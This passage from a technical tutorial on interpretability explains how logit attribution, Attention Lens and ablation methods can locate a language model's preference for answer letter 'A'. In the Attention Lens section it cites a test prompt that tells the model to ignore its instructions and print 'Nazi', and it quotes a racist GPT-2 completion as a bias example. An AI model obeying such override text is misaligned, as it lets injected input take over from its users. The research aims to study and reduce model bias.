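Large terms of opposite sign also occur in real models. *Logit Prisms* (Nguyễn, 2024) divides the logits of the 18-layer Gemma-2B among its components for the prompt "The capital city of France is", and plots "Paris" against eight other capitals. The embedding makes a large positive contribution, and the first attention sublayer makes a negative one of about the same size. These two terms nearly cancel, so together they explain little of why the model prefers Paris to Moscow, although Nguyễn takes large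 terms like these as a likely sign that a layer plays a key role.

Nguyễn suggests that the pattern arises because Gemma-2B uses the same vector for a token in the embedding and the unembedding. The dot product of a vector with itself is large, so the embedding of the input token strongly predicts that same token, and the next module has to cancel this. This explanation is plausible for the input token's logit, but the plots show the logits of capitals, none of which appears in the prompt. A component common to all token vectors could produce the same pattern by raising every logit. Subtracting one capital's logit from another's would then remove most of the pattern. *Logit Prisms* doesn't test either possibility.

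Shared weights can also affect a preference between two letters. The embedding term is (v · x_0)/s, and x_0 at the last position depends only on the last token (in GPT-2, also on its position). If every prompt ends in "Answer:", the last token is always the colon, and with shared weights the letter whose vector is more similar to the colon's gets a small advantage from the embedding term on every question. The term varies from prompt to prompt only because s does.

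In Nguyễn's example, the attention sublayer of layer 15 is the module that separates Paris from the other capitals. Its output points toward "Paris" much more than toward the alternatives. Nguyễn split the sublayer further to find out what it was responding to.

### Heads, positions and neurons

An attention sublayer's term splits into one term per head (plus, in some models, a constant that belongs to no single head), and each head's term splits further by position. The contribution of one head from position j is

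α_j (v · o_j) / s

where α_j is the head's attention weight for position j, and o_j is the vector that the head derives from the hidden state there, after its output matrix. With this formula Nguyễn found that the push toward "Paris" came mainly from the position of "France", through head 6. For a head that pushes toward "A", the same calculation can show whether the push comes from the letter "A" in the list of options, from the text of the first option, or from somewhere else in the prompt.

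The hidden state at each position already contains information from earlier positions, so its contribution to a logit shouldn't be credited entirely to the token at that position. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much of each hidden state comes from each input token and divides the state's contribution in those proportions. In the paper's illustration, two hidden states contribute 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" accounts for half of the first and a quarter of the second, so its share is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

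The test cases were grammatical choices such as "has" or "have", where the subject of the sentence determines the right form. Both the simple and the adjusted version of the attribution identified the decisive word more consistently than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. The adjustment helped most when the decisive word was far from the verb. However, the adjustment relies on estimated proportions, so an adjusted contribution is no longer an exact term in the model's computation.

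An MLP's term splits into neurons. The fixed vector that a neuron writes is its value vector. If neuron u has activation n_u and value vector p_u, its contribution is

n_u (v · p_u) / s

In their primer, Ferrando and colleagues credit Geva and colleagues (2022) with the observation behind this formula. Any constant vector that the MLP adds gets a separate term.

The product v · p_u depends only on the model's weights, so a researcher can compute it for every neuron without running any prompts and list the neurons whose value vectors favor "A". The list doesn't show which of these neurons matter on a given prompt, because their contributions also depend on their activations. With a scale of 1, a neuron with v · p_u = 0.4 contributes nothing if its activation is zero, while one with v · p_u = 0.05 and an activation of 6 contributes 0.3. A negative activation, which many activation functions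 allow, reverses the sign of the contribution.

Nguyễn applied the neuron split to the prompt "7+2=", for which Gemma-2B correctly predicts 9. The MLP of layer 16 favored 9 far more than any other digit. Most of its 16,384 neurons were inactive, and none of the active ones represented 9. One neuron separated odd digits from even ones, one favored 7, another disfavored 7, and two had contributions that rose and fell like a sine wave across the digits. The contributions peaked at 9 only when added together. A preference for "A" could be spread over neurons in the same way, so a search for a single "A neuron" may find nothing even when one MLP produces the whole preference.

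Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built *LM Transparency Tool*, an interactive program for routine inspections of this kind. It lists the tokens that a chosen sublayer, head or neuron promotes and suppresses most. In one of their examples, a small model completes the end year of a war that began in 1732, and the MLP of layer 10 promotes numbers above 32. They say one intended use is finding the parts of a model that amplify biases.

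The value of s does not affect such a list, because dividing every logit by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Comparing one module with another, however, requires the right scale for both.

### Normalizing modules separately

A common mistake is to apply the final normalization to each module's output separately, which divides the output by its own scale instead of the scale of the final hidden state, x_L. The table shows the effect for two invented modules when x_L has a scale of 5.

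| | Module P | Module Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v · output | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Scale of the module's own output | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Correct contribution (divided by 5) | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Contribution with separate normalization | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Module Q contributes 20 times as much as module P, but normalizing each module's output separately ranks P first, with twice as much as Q. This happens because normalization keeps a vector's direction but removes its length, which counts in the actual sum. P writes a tiny vector that points fairly directly toward "A", while Q writes a large one that points mostly elsewhere.

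With LayerNorm, normalizing each term separately causes a second error. Each normalization adds the vector b, so the constant w · b appears in every term instead of once. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, it appears 25 times, once for the embedding and once for each of the 24 sublayers. If w · b is positive, every module seems to lean toward "A".

Published formulas don't always rule out normalizing the terms separately. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) writes LayerNorm around the output of each head and each neuron, and a programmer who took that notation literally would make this mistake. McGrath and colleagues state that they fix the scale at its last-layer value. Li and Gao's study of GPT-2's preference for "A", discussed later, normalizes modules separately. The mistake is easy to detect because the terms no longer add up to D.

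### What the frozen scale leaves out

Freezing the scale divides D exactly, but even the correct terms may not match what happens when a module's contribution is removed. Removing a vector from x_L changes the scale and therefore every other module's term, as *Surrogate Fidelity* also notes. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) and *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), whose terms added up to 0.04 more than an actual D of 4.31, both describe the frozen scale as an approximation. That description fits better when the terms are used to predict the result of an intervention.

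*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured how much this matters for the attention heads of a GPT-2 model. It compared each head's direct logit attribution with its direct effect, which is the change in the logits when the head is removed, later modules keep their original outputs, and the final LayerNorm is recomputed. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the effect (95% interval: 30% to 66%). The difference was zero in a version of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. McGrath and colleagues equate the two, but they hold the LayerNorm scale constant in both. Whether the two agree therefore depends on whether "direct effect" is defined to let the scale change.

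A module's term can differ from the effect of removing the module. Suppose a module's output is half of the final hidden state x_L, so its term is half of D. Without the module, x_L would be half as long, the normalization would divide by a scale half as large, and D would stay the same. *READ* (2026), a method for explaining the output of video models, starts from the objection that the usual split gives some credit to whatever merely rescales the stream, when it should give none.

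*READ* instead credits each layer with the change in the normalized logit when that layer makes its addition. For a whole layer, this change equals the step in the logit lens curve. Both methods' contributions add up to D, but the methods can divide it differently. In the earlier example of a 22-layer model, layer 21 doubled the scale without writing anything toward "A" or "B". Its step in the lens curve was −1.5, but its direct contribution is zero. Layer 22's step was +0.1, and its direct contribution is +0.4. The frozen scale is better for finding which module wrote toward "A", because it assigns zero to any module that writes nothing along v. It doesn't show which modules weaken the contributions of others by enlarging the stream.

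The final rescaling also affects comparisons between prompts. According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring*, it is about the same for every head at a given output step, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it varies between steps. A head that writes the same vector on two prompts, with v · output = 2, contributes 0.4 where the scale is 5 and 0.5 where it is 4. Researchers who average contributions over many prompts can also report the average v · output to see whether a difference comes from the head or the scale.

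### Normalized outputs and capped logits

Two features of some newer models change the calculation. Gemma 2, for example, has both.

The first is an additional normalization at the output of each sublayer, before its vector joins the residual stream. The split into sublayers stays exact, provided that the researcher records the vector after this step, since that is what the model adds to the stream. To split an attention sublayer into heads, one has to freeze a second scale. If t is the scale of the sublayer's combined output before its normalization, and k the learned factors of that normalization, then a head with output h contributes

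v · (k ⊙ h) / (t s)

The same formula works for a neuron, with n_u p_u in place of h. The heads of one sublayer now affect each other's contributions. If one head writes a larger vector, t usually rises and the other heads' contributions shrink, even though their outputs have not changed.

The second feature is a cap on the logits. The model replaces each logit z by

c · tanh(z / c)

which stays between −c and c. The split still holds for the difference before the cap, but the capped difference isn't a sum over modules. Suppose c is 30 and the logits for "A" and "B" are 20 and 17.5. The difference before the cap is 2.5, and the cap reduces it to about 1.7. If a module then raises both logits by 10, the difference before the cap is still 2.5, but the capped difference falls to about 1.1. Subtracting one logit from the other no longer removes the effect of a module that raises all the answer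 letters equally. The simplest solution is to attribute the difference before the cap and report the capped one separately. The cap never changes which of the two letters is ahead.

### Attention Lens

Direct logit attribution applies the model's own unembedding to each head's output. Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Lens*, instead proposed training a separate readout, or lens, for each head, and suggested using the lenses to find the sources of harmful bias. They trained one for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. Each lens is a matrix that turns the head's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it is trained to match the model's final output as closely as possible. Together the lenses have about 5.5 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the model, and took roughly 14,000 GPU hours to train.

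Sakarvadia and colleagues give the example prompt "The first Black president of the United States was a member of the", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Ku Klux Klan". The lens's top 50 tokens for head 8 of layer 9 include "Negro", "Confederacy", "Railroad" and "Confederate". They conclude that this may encourage researchers to investigate the head as a source of racial bias.

The example suggests that the head's output on this prompt carries something related to race and American history, but it is much weaker evidence that the head causes the model's answer. The quoted tokens don't include any part of "Ku Klux Klan", and a head that only retrieves words associated with the topic would produce a similar list without pushing toward that answer. There is also no comparison with a prompt about another president. The lens is trained to predict the model's final output from one head alone, so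 like the tuned lens it can reflect anything that correlates with that output. Its scores don't measure each head's contribution to the logits, and they don't add up to the logits across all heads.

A second example in the same paper, using the same head, makes the topic explanation more likely. When the prompt asks the model to correct the grammar of "The apple are red.", the lens returns mostly common tokens, such as "and", "a" and "in". When the prompt also tells the model to ignore its instructions and print "Nazi", the list fills with words such as "Holocaust", "Reich" and "Germany". The head seems to respond to whichever word in the prompt is striking, which may have been "Black" in the first prompt.

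Sakarvadia and colleagues had not yet tested whether the lenses reflect the heads' causal effects, and call this an essential next step. They had trained lenses for only one model and were unsure of the training objective. They report that the lenses give "richer interpretations" than the unembedding, but a richer list of tokens can still misrepresent a head's effect. Direct logit attribution is a first check that takes less compute because it needs no training. It measures the head's contribution to the logit of "Ku" minus that of "Democratic", once for the original prompt and once with the word "Black" left out.

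## Ablating modules and measuring the change

Direct logit attribution counts only what a module itself adds toward "A" or "B". A module can also change D by changing what later modules add, and ablation measures both effects together. McGrath and colleagues show that the change in D measured by ablation corresponds to the total effect in causal inference.

An ablation sweep repeats the measurement for every module:

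1. Run the model on a prompt and record D.
2. Run it again, and replace one module's output, for example with zeros.
3. Run the remaining layers on the changed hidden state, so that every later module recomputes its own output, and record the new D.
4. Restore the module, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next one.
5. Repeat the sweep on other prompts and average the changes.

The effect of a module is

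E = D(intact) − D(ablated)

so a positive effect means that the module pushes toward "A". (McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so signs need checking when comparing papers.) Unlike the terms of direct logit attribution, the effects don't have to add up to D. Two modules may both depend on a third, and later modules may offset part of an ablation, a response known as self-repair.

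A sweep takes one run per module for every prompt, although the layers before the ablated module don't need recomputing. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), in 2019 Michel and colleagues introduced sweeps that ablate one attention head at a time. They tried the method on BERT, a language model with 144 heads, and found that most heads contributed very little to its accuracy.

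### Module outputs and hidden states

Ablation replaces what one module adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself. If the module is the attention sublayer of layer l and the replacement is zero, the update becomes

x_l = x_(l-1) + m_l

where the MLP now computes m_l from x_(l-1) alone. The embedding and everything that earlier layers added still reach the later layers. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, rely on this when they replace the output of one sublayer at a time, since the rest of the stream carries through. Zeroing both a_l and m_l amounts to skipping the layer.

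Setting the hidden state x_l to zero has a different effect, because it deletes the embedding and the output of every module up to layer l. Suppose the MLP of layer 3 produces the whole preference for "A" in a 24-layer model. Zeroing the attention output of layer 20 doesn't change the preference, but zeroing the hidden state after layer 10, 15 or 20 removes it. Zeroing each hidden state in turn would therefore make every layer from the third onward look responsible.

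This mistake is easy to make in code. In many implementations, the function for a whole layer returns x_l, so setting "the layer's output" to zero erases the stream. The functions for the attention sublayer and the MLP usually return only what those modules add. One symptom is that D is the same for all prompts of a given length when the layer's output is zeroed at every position, because no information about the prompt remains.

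### Choosing units and positions

A researcher can ablate a layer, a sublayer, a head or a neuron. To ablate one head, the researcher replaces only that head's vector in the sum that makes up a_l. To ablate a neuron, the researcher only needs to replace its activation, since its value vector is fixed. Some methods for reducing demographic bias set selected neurons to zero.

Smaller units make a sweep more expensive. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLPs but 239,616 MLP neurons, according to Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Nobody wants to run a model 239,616 times per prompt, so researchers estimate the effects from a gradient instead:

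E ≈ (original output − replacement) · ∂D/∂output

One backward pass gives the gradient for every unit. The formula assumes D changes at a constant rate between the original output and the replacement. If the gradient is near zero at the original output, the estimate is near zero too, even if a full replacement would change D a lot. A common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the unmodified prompt and the altered one.

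The estimates depend heavily on the method. Li and Subramani scored heads and MLPs on the same prompts with two refined versions of this formula, and the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For a given task, the two methods' sets of top modules shared 23% of their combined members, while sets from the same method for two different tasks shared 56%. Anyone who uses such a method to shortlist modules should therefore actually ablate them.

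The top-ranked units also change more from prompt to prompt when the units are smaller. Li and Subramani kept only the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of a task's prompts. For a typical prompt, these included most of the top heads and MLPs (a median of 78% or 89%, depending on the method) but only about 4% of the top neurons. Li and Subramani selected units that supported the right answer, which differs between prompts. A constant preference for "A" may come from a more stable set of neurons, but testing this requires more than one prompt.

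The result of an ablation also depends on which token positions are ablated. D comes from the last position, but a head can affect it from earlier positions. Suppose a head marks the first option at the position of its letter, and a later head carries that mark to the end of the prompt. Zeroing the marking head at the last position then does nothing, while zeroing it at every position removes the preference. McGrath and colleagues ablate only at the last position, as do Guo and colleagues, so their results cover only what modules write there. These results are not comparable with those from a study that ablates the same head at every position.

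### What to put in the module's place

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, removes everything the module adds, including the part that is the same on every prompt. But if an MLP always adds roughly the same large vector, later layers have learned to work with it, and removing it gives them a hidden state unlike any in training. Their behavior may then have little to do with the module's normal role. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes zero ablation as noisy for this reason.

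Ablating a head also changes the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head of Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The scale of the last hidden state fell on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output from unrelated text. A smaller scale makes every remaining contribution larger, because the normalization divides by it. Suppose the raw difference between "A" and "B" is 4.0 and the scale is 2.0, so D is 2.0. A head supplies 0.4 of the raw difference. If zeroing it lowers the scale to 1.7, D rises to 3.6 / 1.7, or about 2.1, even though the head had contributed toward "A". Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a real head in the last layer sometimes increased the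 logit it had supported.

Mean ablation replaces a module's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which keeps the constant part and removes what is specific to the prompt. This makes unusual hidden states less likely, but doesn't rule them out. If a module writes +1 along some direction on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, a value it never produces. Li and Subramani compute a separate average for each token position, which works best when all prompts follow one template. Otherwise, the average for position 40 may combine the output at the letter "B" in one prompt with the output at part of the question in another.

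Resample ablation replaces a module's output with its output on another prompt. The replacement is a value that occurs naturally, but it may conflict with what the other modules have computed about the current prompt. A single replacement also gives a noisy measurement. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found that the results varied considerably from prompt to prompt.

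The other prompt can be random or carefully chosen. For a multiple-choice question, a natural choice is the same question with the right answer moved from "A" to "B", so that the swap removes little besides information about the answer's position. Li and Janson (2024) call this counterfactual ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They consider it the best of the earlier methods where suitable pairs of prompts exist, but someone has to design the pairs for each task.

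Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, uses one constant vector for all prompts, like mean ablation. They choose the vector a* that changes the model's predictions least:

a* = argmin over a of the average loss between the predictions with the output set to a and the original predictions

They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They reason that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, and the effect of this deletion is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, zeros might be close to the module's output for a prompt about something else. Every constant deletes the same information, so the constant that does the least harm also does the least spoofing.

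On a test where GPT-2 has to choose between two names, the loss from the optimal constant for the median head or MLP was 11% of the loss from zeros, 18% of the loss from random resampling and 33% of the loss from the mean. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing. That makes sense for their question of how much the model depends on a module's information about the prompt. But if a module adds a constant push toward "A", the optimal constant keeps that push, because removing it would change the predictions. The change caused by zeroing then counts as spoofing, even though it is the effect that a study of token-level preference is meant to find.

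### A preference that mean ablation leaves in place

Suppose a module writes 1.5 toward "A" on every prompt, plus 0.3 when the right answer is at "A" and minus 0.3 when it is at "B". The 1.5 is the preference, and the 0.3 term depends on the content. The table shows how much each replacement reduces D, assuming that the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the scale stays fixed and the outputs of later modules don't change.

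| | Right answer at "A" | Right answer at "B" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Module's contribution | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Removed by zeros | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Removed by the mean | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Removed by a swap with the opposite prompt | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Zeroing removes the whole preference. Mean ablation inserts 1.5, the average of 1.8 and 1.2, and the swap exchanges 1.8 for 1.2, so neither changes the preference. (A negative entry means the replacement raises D.) Optimal ablation would insert a value close to the mean. A researcher who used only mean ablation and averaged the results would conclude that this module does not contribute to the preference for "A".

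The replacement can also reverse a ranking. Another module might write +0.9 when the right answer is at "A" and −0.9 when it is at "B", so it has no preference for either letter. The squared change in D, averaged over both prompts, is as follows.

| | Constant module (1.5 ± 0.3) | Content module (0 ± 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 2.34 | 0.81 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Swap | 0.36 | 3.24 |

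Zeroing ranks the constant module first, while mean ablation and swapping both rank the content module first, by a factor of nine. The rankings differ because mean ablation and swapping measure what makes D vary between prompts, and a token-level preference is the part of D that doesn't vary. Likewise, swapping "nurse" for "engineer" can find modules that respond to the job title, but not one that favors "he" over "she" after every title.

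One way to remove the constant without using zeros is to replace the module's output with its average over other inputs, such as ordinary text. If the module writes 0.2 toward "A" on average there, this removes 1.6 and 1.0 of the preference on the two prompts, an average of 1.3. The replacement keeps whatever the module adds to all text, which later layers may depend on. It also keeps any push toward "A" that the module adds to all text, for instance because "A" is a common English word.

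Another option is to run the sweep twice, replacing each module's output first with zeros and then with its mean over the multiple-choice prompts. In the example, the average effect is 1.5 with zeros and 0 with the mean, and the difference comes from the constant part of the output. In a real model, the difference also includes any disruption that the missing constant causes in later layers, so a large difference justifies a closer look but isn't enough to localize the bias.

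### How much the choice matters in practice

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) systematically tested how such choices affect a localization. Their experiments restored a module's output rather than removing it, as an ablation does. They altered a prompt so that the model no longer gave the original answer, then restored one module's output from the original prompt and measured how much of the answer came back. To alter the prompt, they either replaced a key word with a similar one (changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in") or added random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens.

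On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, adding noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16. The peak was barely visible with swapped words, and across settings it was two to five times higher with noise. The two methods also identified different sets of heads in GPT-2 small, whichever metric Zhang and Nanda used, when the task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to".

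Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and they have some direct evidence. Three heads known as name movers copy the right name to the output, and on intact prompts they give it 58% of their attention on average. A swap preserves this pattern with the two names exchanged. With noise, the heads divide their attention between the names, 26% to 21%. Zhang and Nanda have the same concern about any intervention that creates unnatural hidden states, including ablation, though they didn't test ablation.

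Which word was changed mattered as much as how it was changed. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every method. Similarly, in a multiple-choice test, moving the right answer would highlight different modules than renaming the options would.

Some metrics can miss a module's effect completely. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the right name's score. After a swap, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The measured change was −0.022, too small to reach the detection threshold of about −0.027 (two standard deviations below the average head). The head was detected using the logit difference, which has no such floor.

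Zhang and Nanda also compared the effect of restoring several neighboring MLPs together with the summed effects of restoring them one at a time. The joint effect typically peaked at least 20% higher than the sum, and in one setting with a five-layer window its peak was 1.75 times as high. They recommend starting with single layers. A result for a window applies to the whole window and doesn't show that the middle layer is responsible.

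More recent experiments compare different replacements for an ablated module's output. Guo and colleagues zeroed the output of each of the 24 sublayers of GPT-2 small on factual prompts, then instead replaced it with the same sublayer's output on a similar prompt. The first layer's MLP ranked ninth by zeroing but first by their swap-based score, and the squared change in the logit difference was 2.3 times as large with the swap as with zeroing. The model normally completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo", but inserting the MLP's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" pushed "Yahoo" down to rank 95. The swap had much less effect when both prompts were about the same kind of fact, which suggests that this MLP mainly carries information about the type of question.

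Multiple-choice prompts could reverse this result. They all end in "Answer:", so the first layer's MLP probably writes almost the same vector at the last position every time. Swapping that vector between prompts would then change very little, and only replacing it with zeros or an average from other text could reveal a constant push toward "A".

Li and Subramani, on the other hand, found that zero and mean ablation largely agree. Across pairs of tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for sets of heads and MLPs, and of 0.80 to 0.86 for sets of neurons. They removed whole sets of important modules and measured accuracy, which depends on information about the prompt. Both replacements delete that information. The agreement doesn't carry over to a constant preference, where the methods differ by design. (Ahmad,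 Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat all these replacements as different doses of a single intervention.)

### Damage that looks like debiasing

The table shows how the general damage that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about can be mistaken for successful removal of the preference. It starts from the earlier example, where D is +5 or −1 depending on where the right answer is. One ablation removes only the preference, and the other shrinks every logit by 60%. Logits are measured relative to their average over the vocabulary because their baseline is arbitrary.

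| | Intact | Preference removed | All logits shrunk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D, right answer at "A" | +5.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| D, right answer at "B" | −1.0 | −3.0 | −0.4 |
| Preference (average of the two) | +2.0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Content (half the difference) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Average logit of "A" | 12.0 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Average logit of "B" | 10.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

The damaging ablation removes 60% of the preference, but the content row shows that it also removes 60% of the model's ability to tell the right answer from the wrong one. Measuring only the preference would miss this damage. The separate logits also reveal it, since the targeted ablation lowers only "A", while the damaging one lowers both letters toward the vocabulary average. This pattern is a clue rather than a strict test, because a targeted ablation could also lower "A" and raise "B".

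Accuracy alone would miss this kind of damage. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change which token has the highest logit, so the model gives the same answers. Perplexity on unrelated text is more sensitive. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the geometric mean of p falls from 10% to 5%, perplexity doubles from 10 to 20. Accuracy on unrelated tasks is still useful for finding damage to particular abilities, which perplexity can hide because it averages over all the text.

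Removing any part of a network may do some harm, so researchers also need to know what removing other modules would have done. Li and Subramani compare each located set with a random set that has the same number of heads and the same number of MLPs:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the located set) / intact accuracy

In the experiments, ablating the located sets of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy clearly more than ablating random sets on five of six tasks, three of them multiple-choice tests. To study a preference, one would instead compare how much ablating each set reduces the size of the preference.

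The same sets failed a stricter comparison. Removing the set located for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing the sets located for other tasks (5.4 points with another way of selecting the modules). The sets consisted largely of MLPs necessary for every task. Sets of neurons were far more task-specific, with gaps of 27 to 29 points. Ablating a head or MLP can therefore do more harm than a random ablation even if that module has no special connection to the behavior. For a preference, the corresponding check is to ablate the located module on tasks without answer letters and see whether the ablation does as much harm there.

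The random modules should also come from similar depths. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task, so it would stand out against almost any random choice from later layers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, match the amount of damage as well. They tested whether removing the three name movers activates a particular group of backup heads. For controls, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, harm to the task and overall change to the output. A score for identifying the backup heads, where chance is 0.5, was 0.94 after removing the name movers and averaged 0.40 after removing the matched sets. A study of answer letters could use the same design. If removing random heads raises perplexity and reduces the preference for "A" by the same amounts as removing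 the located head, then removing the located head has probably only damaged the model.

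## Why projection and ablation give different answers

Direct logit attribution and ablation can give very different numbers for the same module, even when a researcher computes both correctly, because they measure different effects. Suppose a researcher replaces one module's output on one prompt. Causal inference distinguishes three quantities:

- The direct effect is the drop in D if every other module keeps its output from the intact run.
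- The total effect is the drop in D if all later modules recompute their outputs.
- The indirect effect is the drop in D if the module keeps its original output, but all later modules produce what they would have produced after the replacement.

These are the definitions McGrath and colleagues use, with the sign reversed so that a positive effect means a push toward "A". Ablation measures the total effect because later modules run on the changed hidden state. Direct logit attribution gives the exact direct effect if the replacement is zero and the final normalization keeps its original scale.

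With another replacement ã in place of the original output a, the direct effect is

v · (a − ã) / s

so it also depends on how far the replacement itself pushes toward "A". McGrath and colleagues treat that push as negligible. This is reasonable for their factual prompts, since a module's output on an unrelated prompt rarely promotes the same fact. For a constant preference, however, the push can be as large as the original one. Swapping outputs between multiple-choice prompts then leaves the preference in place, as shown earlier, so the two methods disagree before any later module has reacted. A fair comparison uses zeros for the ablation, or subtracts the replacement's own contribution from the attribution.

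Only a module's output at the last position can affect the answer directly, so a head that marks option "A" at the position of its letter, as in the earlier example, has only an indirect effect.

### The five-term example under ablation

In the earlier two-layer example, attention 1 contributed +2.0 to D and attention 2 contributed −1.2. Suppose attention 2 reads the vector that attention 1 wrote and writes −0.6 times that vector. Suppose also that there are no other interactions and that the final scale stays at 1.

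| Term | Intact | Attention 1 zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Attention 1 | +2.0 | 0 |
| MLP 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Attention 2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| MLP 2 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| D | +2.5 | +1.7 |

Zeroing attention 1 lowers D from 2.5 to 1.7, so its total effect is 0.8, although its direct contribution is 2.0. The difference is its indirect effect through attention 2. If attention 1 keeps its output and only attention 2's output goes to zero, D rises from 2.5 to 3.7, so the indirect effect is −1.2. When the scale is fixed, D is a sum over modules, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

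Ablating each module in turn gives the following results.

| Module | Direct contribution | Ablation effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention 1 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| MLP 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Attention 2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| MLP 2 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Sum | +2.0 | +0.8 |

The direct contributions add up to 2.0, and the embedding's 0.5 brings the total to D. The ablation effects add up to only 0.8, because attention 2's −1.2 is counted twice, once in its own row and once as part of attention 1's effect. Someone who divided each effect by D would conclude that the four modules together account for 32% of the preference, although they supply 80% of it.

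Ablation effects can also add up to more than the whole preference, so they can't be read as shares of it. Suppose a head contributes nothing directly, but an MLP turns its output into a push of 2.0 toward "A". Zeroing either the head or the MLP lowers D by 2.0, so the two effects add up to 4.0, although the preference is only 2.0.

### Factual recall in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. One prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and the correct completion is "baseball". For each prompt, they took the model's highest-ranked token and measured its logit relative to the vocabulary average. They computed the direct contribution of each attention sublayer and MLP to this logit. They then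 ablated the same sublayer by replacing its output with its outputs from 15 other prompts, and averaged the results.

They expected the ablation effect to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since ablation removes that contribution and may also break later modules that depend on it. But the ablation effect was smaller on most prompts and in most layers. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, which is consistent with their modules preparing information for later modules to use. The last layers had only direct effects, because few modules come after them.

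To find out why ablation had so little effect, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every later module's direct contribution after each ablation. When they ablated the attention sublayer of layer 18, the attention sublayer of layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the contributions of the other attention sublayers barely changed. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many of the later MLPs had been lowering the logit of the top token, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

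McGrath and colleagues then measured how predictable this compensation was. For each ablation, they added up the changes in all later modules' direct contributions, and for each attention layer they fitted a straight line relating this sum to the ablated layer's own direct effect. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The slope, which measures the size of the compensation, was below 1 at every layer after the thirteenth, so the later modules restored only part of what the ablation removed. In their conclusion, they estimate that the middle layers restore about 70%. At that rate, a module with a direct effect of 2.0 would have a total effect of only 0.6.

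The source of the compensation changes with depth. After early ablations, it came mostly from later attention sublayers. By layer 22, changes in the MLPs predicted it better. At layer 23, where the fit was best, almost all of it came from MLPs that stopped lowering the top token's logit, so hardly any attention sublayer was taking over the lost function. The paper still attributes the 92% to the Hydra effect.

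These experiments concern the token the model favors on each prompt, which is usually the right answer. If late MLPs lower the score of any token that is ahead, they would also erase part of a preference for "A", and ablating the source of that preference would change D by less than the source contributes. McGrath and colleagues did not test this.

### Erasure and backup

McGrath and colleagues use a simplified model to show that two mechanisms can make a module's ablation effect smaller than its direct contribution. Under erasure, a later module cancels what the first one wrote, so removing the first module also removes the cancellation. With a backup, the later module is inactive unless the first one is missing, when it takes over. In the extreme version of either mechanism, ablating the first module has no effect. The table shows partial versions of both, in which attention 1 has a direct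 contribution of 2.0 and an ablation effect of 0.8.

| | Erasure, intact | Erasure, attention 1 zeroed | Backup, intact | Backup, attention 1 zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention 1 | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Attention 2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Other terms | +1.7 | +1.7 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| D | +2.5 | +1.7 | +3.7 | +2.9 |

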